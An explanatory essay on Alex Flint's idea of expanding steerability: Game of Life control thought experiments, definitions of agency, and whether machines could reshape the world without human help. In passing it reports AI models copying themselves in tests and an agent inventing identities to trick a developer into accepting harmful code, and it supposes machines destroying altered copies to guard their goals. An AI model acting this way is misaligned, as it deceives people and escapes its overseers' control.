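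Such a definition needs no input and output channels. Researchers usually measure intelligence by the actions an agent takes in response to its observations, so they have to know what it can observe and do. A pattern spreading across a Life grid has no obvious senses or limbs, and its edge keeps moving. To measure its influence, you only have to try different patterns in the corner, run the rules and compare the results. Flint concedes that it may be hard to predict which patterns will be influential. No method can predict this for every pattern, because Life can run any program, and no method can predict what every program will eventually do.

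A supernova affects a region far larger than the original star without any cognition. To exclude supernovas, Flint requires that a pattern be able to arrange matter into any shape that has a short description. Ordinary steerability would exclude them too, because nobody could get a star to explode into a chosen picture by making small changes to it.

The mold is a harder case because it steers the appearance of a planet without evident cognition. If its genes can respond only to altitude and latitude, it can't draw a face on Mars, which has no landscape of that shape, so Flint's requirement excludes it. The AI hypothesis then doesn't cover his own leading example of expanding steerability. If we drop the requirement so that the mold qualifies, it becomes a counterexample to the hypothesis.

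Even with the requirement, a commenter's idea for Life looks like a counterexample. A self-copying pattern could track its position and switch itself on or off to form the face. On Flint's grid, each of its two coordinates would take about 100 bits. Whenever a machine built a copy to the east, it would increase the first coordinate, then use a little arithmetic to determine whether the new position was inside an eye, the mouth or neither. The designer could draw any other simple picture by changing the arithmetic. If someone solves the ash problem, such a machine could meet Flint's requirement while representing little more than its own position. If we counted this as cognition, the hypothesis would rule out very little.

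Another commenter argued that a hard-coded strategy should be enough because a random region is statistically the same everywhere, so whatever clears one part of the ash will clear the rest. Finding the strategy might take great intelligence, but the pattern written into the corner to carry it out wouldn't need any. Flint replied that matter in our universe is spread roughly evenly too, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. He is interested in intelligence because of its power to influence the future, so if unintelligent machines could do the same, he would rather study those.

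A third commenter brought up trees and bacteria, which started small and have radically reshaped the Earth. Flint accepted the examples. He sees no difference in kind among trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, but he does see one between all of these and rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens or the self-driving cars of 2021. In another comment, he wrote that he had nearly named his conjecture "the life hypothesis". The commenter objected that only some of the first group are intelligent, and that if Flint saw the life hypothesis and the AI hypothesis as so similar, he must be using a very unusual definition of AI. Flint answered that he would call a robot an AI if it gathered resources and reproduced as well as a bacterium.

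The name "the life hypothesis" would have fit the evidence better, because trees, bacteria and the mold all grow, repair damage and copy themselves but don't form hypotheses. One commenter proposed a change to the control question that would give cognition a larger role. We could draw the surroundings from a huge range of structured worlds, with simpler worlds more likely, instead of filling them with uniform noise. Designers can study random ash in advance and build what they learn into the pattern, but they couldn't prepare it for every structure, so it would have to learn for itself. Whether control requires intelligence may therefore depend less on the size of the region than on how much the designers know about it beforehand.

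### Levers and agents

If an observer runs many grids and finds that changes to the corner reliably change the final picture, the observer has learned that whoever sets the corner has power over the grid. The pattern in the corner may still have no goals, just as a printing press can change a country's politics though only its users care about politics. Conversely, as one commenter noted, someone could build a very smart AI that doesn't want to affect the future much.

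It is also unclear what has the influence. In the control question, you can set the corner's cells in any way, so a positive answer would be a fact about Life's rules. This suits Flint's larger claim that the possibility of AI is a deep property of physics, as the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction is. But it doesn't identify any pattern as an agent. If we allowed such drastic changes to a lump of soil, it would count as steerable too, because someone could rearrange its atoms into a mold. To distinguish steerable objects from others, we have to allow only small changes.

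The AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna included such a restriction when they defined Flint's robustness and retargetability for Life. They place a finite pattern p into a context c, which supplies all the cells around it, and write c(p) for the combined starting state. For a set of contexts C and a target property P,

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the run starting from c(p) reaches P

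A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if there is one set of contexts in which, for each goal, some small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. This definition does not specify how to measure "small".

One of Kumar and Krakovna's examples is a glider gun. You can rotate it to fire into any of the four quadrants, which gives you two bits of control at unlimited distance. Yet Flint cites it as a pattern that can't determine the fate of the grid. Both judgments are reasonable because they assume different contexts. Kumar and Krakovna consider only contexts with stationary objects that leave the gun's path clear, while Flint requires a pattern to succeed in nearly all random surroundings.

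Kumar and Krakovna also suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. If a small change by the designer can give a pattern a new target, a stray glider may accidentally make a similar change, for instance by altering a computer's input. A machine that resolved the control question would have to protect its description of the face from such changes while leaving it easy to edit at the start. Their definitions also don't determine whose goal the face is. A pattern is usually robust for many properties, so an observer who sees what it reliably achieves can narrow down its possible goals but can't identify a single one.

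Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a better way to tell a lever from an agent. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In one example, a mouse chooses to go left or right to reach some cheese. If the floor becomes so icy that heading left usually takes the mouse to the right, a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose differently.

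Suppose Life's rules changed so that the smiley machine's cleaning method spread ash instead of removing it. A hard-coded machine would use the same method anyway and fail. Its designers would have chosen another method if they had known of the change before setting the corner. By this test, the designers are agents and the machine is their lever. The mold's status depends on the timescale. A single mold wouldn't change its rule for growing if northern Mars became poisonous, but natural selection might change the rule over many generations. However, the test requires someone to first choose the variables that describe the system and its surroundings, whereas Flint wanted a definition that would work without well-defined channels between the two.

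Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such choices are unavoidable. They argue that a system has each of four properties earlier writers had proposed as essential to agency only relative to a frame of reference: a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting. For example, we can describe almost any behavior, even a rock's, as the pursuit of some goal unless we have already decided which goals count.

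Influence depends on a frame, just as the mold's steerability depends on which features of Mars we look at. But observers who share a frame can measure a pattern's influence without agreeing on where its boundary lies or whether it has a goal. This makes influence useful for finding things that could reshape a large region. To find out whether such a thing would get around an obstacle its makers hadn't foreseen, an observer would also have to test how it adapts.

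## Whether machines could gain this property without human help

Flint writes that as of May 2021, nothing non-biological on Earth had expanding steerability without continuing help from people. Truly intelligent machines might change this by gathering resources, maintaining and upgrading themselves, and reproducing. Their initial configuration might then determine much of their effect on their part of the universe. All life appears to descend from one tiny organism that lived about four billion years ago, and Flint thinks people would be setting "a second seed" in motion by building such machines.

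The comparison requires all three claims. If machines always depended on people, they would only extend what people can do. If they spread on their own but nobody could choose their effects, they would be more like a wildfire than the Martian mold.

### The rovers and the empty planet

Flint supports the first claim with two examples. Space agencies have put several robots on Mars, and none has had effects that spread the way the mold's might. The data the rovers sent back had large effects on Earth, but Flint credits those to the people who received it. This is fairly weak evidence about what machines could do, since nobody designed a rover to build more rovers.

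Flint's other example is a thought experiment in which all biological life disappears tomorrow but every machine is left running. He expects the machines to wind down quite quickly. Much of the software behind internet services needs near-constant attention from people, and the rest would stop when the power grid failed. Some satellites and perhaps some nuclear-powered underground computers would last longer, but they would not grow in number or influence.

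Flint doesn't give a threshold between winding up and winding down, but a simple growth formula supplies one. If each working machine breaks at a rate d per year, and the machines build replacements at a rate b per machine per year without human help, their number after t years is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

Life on Earth has mostly reproduced at least as fast as it has died. Without people, machines would produce almost no new machines. If machines fail at a constant rate and last five years on average, only about one in 22,000 will still work after fifty years.

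The thought experiment covers all the world's machines together, including the factories and power stations, whereas expanding steerability is a property of a small object. This makes it strong evidence for Flint's claim, because if all the machines together can't keep themselves going, no small part of them is likely to grow into a full replacement. The reverse doesn't follow, since an automated economy as large as today's might run indefinitely on Earth even if no rock-sized piece of it could rebuild the rest on Mars.

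A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, still depends on people. In January 2003 the 376-byte Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, and its author could have given it a different effect on all of them by adding a few more bytes. But the worm copied only information. People supplied the computers and electricity, and people removed the worm.

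### What machines do unaided in 2026

Software has come much closer to independence since Flint wrote. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the leading models were beginning to automate research and make original discoveries by August 2026. OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

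AI systems also help to build their successors. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, calls this recursive self-improvement and considers it a major factor in his lab's growing capabilities. According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), the work includes designing model architectures, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. But Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs by itself, and he said that people will keep overseeing it.

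The lab had been more cautious in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even though AI was automating some components. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives the lab's figures for September. AI made 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code into the lab's software counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote core parts. A request could count as fully autonomous with up to two rounds of human instruction, so the 11.9% figure probably overstates how much work would continue if all the engineers left.

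Huxiu explains the gap between code written and progress made with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI can do 90% of a project's work, even infinitely fast AI makes the project only ten times faster, because people still have to do the remaining tenth at their old pace. But Flint asks whether machines could manage without human help, and in that case the remaining tenth never gets done and the project stops.

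Machines are much further from independence on the physical side. Huxiu notes that training a large model takes months and requires gigawatt-scale electricity and cooling, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. To expand, a lab has to wait for chip deliveries and for data centers that take years to build. The machines that print the most advanced chips each have around 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and people install and repair them. A bacterium, by contrast, can build every part of another bacterium from simple chemicals in under an hour.

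Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves onto other computers, and some models have done so in controlled conditions. These models are more like the Slammer worm than the mold, because a copied model is a file that can't do anything without a working computer. The copies might spread very fast through the world's existing computers, but the number of computers would limit them, and that number would fall without repairs.

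### Robots and other people's hands

Flint later made AI's lack of physical ability his main complaint about the debate over how suddenly AI might become powerful. In a comment from around the end of 2022, he wrote that a person walking around a city or visiting an airport sees "shockingly few robots", and none doing anything like general-purpose work. He added that videos of amazing robots were common, but the robots themselves were always "just around the corner". Another commenter, Raemon, replied that robot cars already existed. Raemon thought AI was not yet in charge of systems where a failure would be extremely damaging, and that this might be true of critical digital systems too.

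Raemon was right about the cars. Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel, and it has since expanded to several other American cities. Robots at Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, have been assembling other robots since the early 2000s, sometimes for weeks without supervision. Both kinds of machine do useful physical work, but neither is close to maintaining itself. People clean and repair the cars and supply the robot factory with parts and power.

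An AI without a body might also act by instructing people. Flint tested this soon after ChatGPT came out by asking it to guide him through a kitchen task in steps of ten seconds or less. For comparison, a friend in another room guided him by text message. ChatGPT never gave him specific instructions. Flint suspected it had learned to satisfy idle curiosity without learning much about how the world works, though he didn't think the experiment had demonstrated this.

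By 2026, AI agents were trying harder to get things done through people. Axios describes a cybersecurity evaluation with unusually loose restrictions in which one of Anthropic's agents invented identities and tried to trick a real software developer into accepting harmful code. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed the episode, which caused no known harm. If such attempts succeed, an AI could depend on people for physical work without those people knowing what they were helping it do.

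### Concern without agency

Flint had already distinguished between needing people and obeying them in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021). There he calls a system powerful if a small change to it would disproportionately affect the future of life on the planet. This is close to steerability, but the system doesn't have to start small. Courts, financial systems and governments all qualify, and they all use people as building-blocks. A court, for example, couldn't serve a summons without the people who work there. Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it relies on a huge number of people to maintain its software, data centers, generators and routers.

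Flint adds that these people generally can't influence or shut down the system they belong to. This is hard to reconcile with the steerability essay, where he discounts effects that happen through people. An electrician who keeps a data center running has no say in what its models do. So the evidence that machines still need people in 2026 shows that they couldn't outlast us, but not that the people they need are in control.

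Flint argues for concern without assuming that AI will have goals or act as an agent. People can improve almost anything they can tinker with, but they haven't been able to tinker with human minds, so every powerful system so far has had human parts that nobody could steadily improve. AI may allow powerful systems without human parts. People would then improve every level of these systems, and human power would grow within years or decades. Past gains in human power have increased the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, so Flint argues that we should expect another rapid gain to do the same. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

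The argument applies equally to goal-directed agents, gradually automated factories and bureaucracies, and computer emulations of human minds. Its weakest step is the historical one, because we have only one civilization to learn from and much of the increase in risk comes from a few technologies of the past century, such as nuclear weapons. Flint accepts that some gains in power have made people safer, and claims only that such gains make people less safe by default.

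Events have also happened in a different order from the one in Flint's argument. AI is already increasing what people can do in mathematics and software, while people remain building-blocks at every stage. This makes the concern more pressing than his argument requires, because the rapid gain in power has come before machines are self-sufficient.

Flint thought that humanity wasn't handling the change well because companies were releasing AI as fast as ordinary economic incentives led them to. If people had coordinated on a safer pace, he reasoned, we would expect releases to be slower than that. In November 2026 some AI leaders proposed slowing down. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a ceiling on AI capability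 that would rise gradually.

### Whether anyone could steer the second seed

Even if machines learn to maintain themselves, Flint's comparison with the origin of life holds only if their first configuration continues to matter. A commenter on the steerability essay asked where the steerability of the first organism was. It's hard to see which features of today's world anyone could have chosen by altering that organism, though the spread of its descendants and of certain molecules, such as proteins, may have been predictable.

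At least one consequence of the first organism may have been steerable. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, though the mirror-image forms would work just as well in a mirror-image cell. If someone had built the first organism the other way round, and it had found suitable food, its descendants would probably all be mirror images today. That is one bit of control over a whole planet for four billion years, but over something that hardly matters to us. No known change to the first cell would have made elephants more likely or wars less likely. Flint's best example of a seed therefore had enormous consequences, very few of which anyone could have steered.

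Machines that copy themselves could gradually lose the settings their designers chose. Suppose the designers choose one of two settings with equal odds, and each new machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the opposite setting from its parent. After a thousand generations, a machine's setting carries only about 0.013 bits of information about the original choice. Error checking can prevent this loss. If it reduces the rate to one error per billion copies, almost the whole bit survives. Natural selection is harder to stop. If one altered machine among a trillion leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the others, its descendants will be as numerous as all the others combined after about 2,800 generations.

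The best reply is that a machine with a goal could protect that goal in a way an evolving lineage doesn't. A successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one, so the machine would have a reason to inspect its copies and destroy any that had changed. Bacteria repair their DNA, but they don't compare their descendants with a plan. Flint makes a related point when he says an AI that systematically dismantled things would still be an optimizing system, because it "systematically preserves its own integrity". But preserving a goal through a redesign is harder than preserving a body. A machine that builds a more capable successor has to make sure the successor has the same goal, which is the problem alignment researchers now face with AI.

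Competition would reduce each designer's influence even if every machine kept its goal perfectly. If two companies each pick one of two goals at random, and chance decides whose machines prevail, the outcome provides only 0.19 bits of information about either company's choice. With ten companies, it provides less than 0.01 bits. People may also redesign the machines later, as AI developers do now with each new model. Redesign would weaken the first configuration's influence but let people correct mistakes in it.

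Another comment on the essay correctly pointed out that the second seed is itself an effect of the first, so the two aren't independent beginnings. They still differ in an important way, because nobody configured the first organism, whereas people will configure the machines. How much this difference matters depends on whether developers can tell which goals their training methods produce. If they can't, a machine that guards its goals could spread an accident of training across a galaxy, and its developers would have had no more control over the result than someone moving Flint's rock has over the weather thirty years later.
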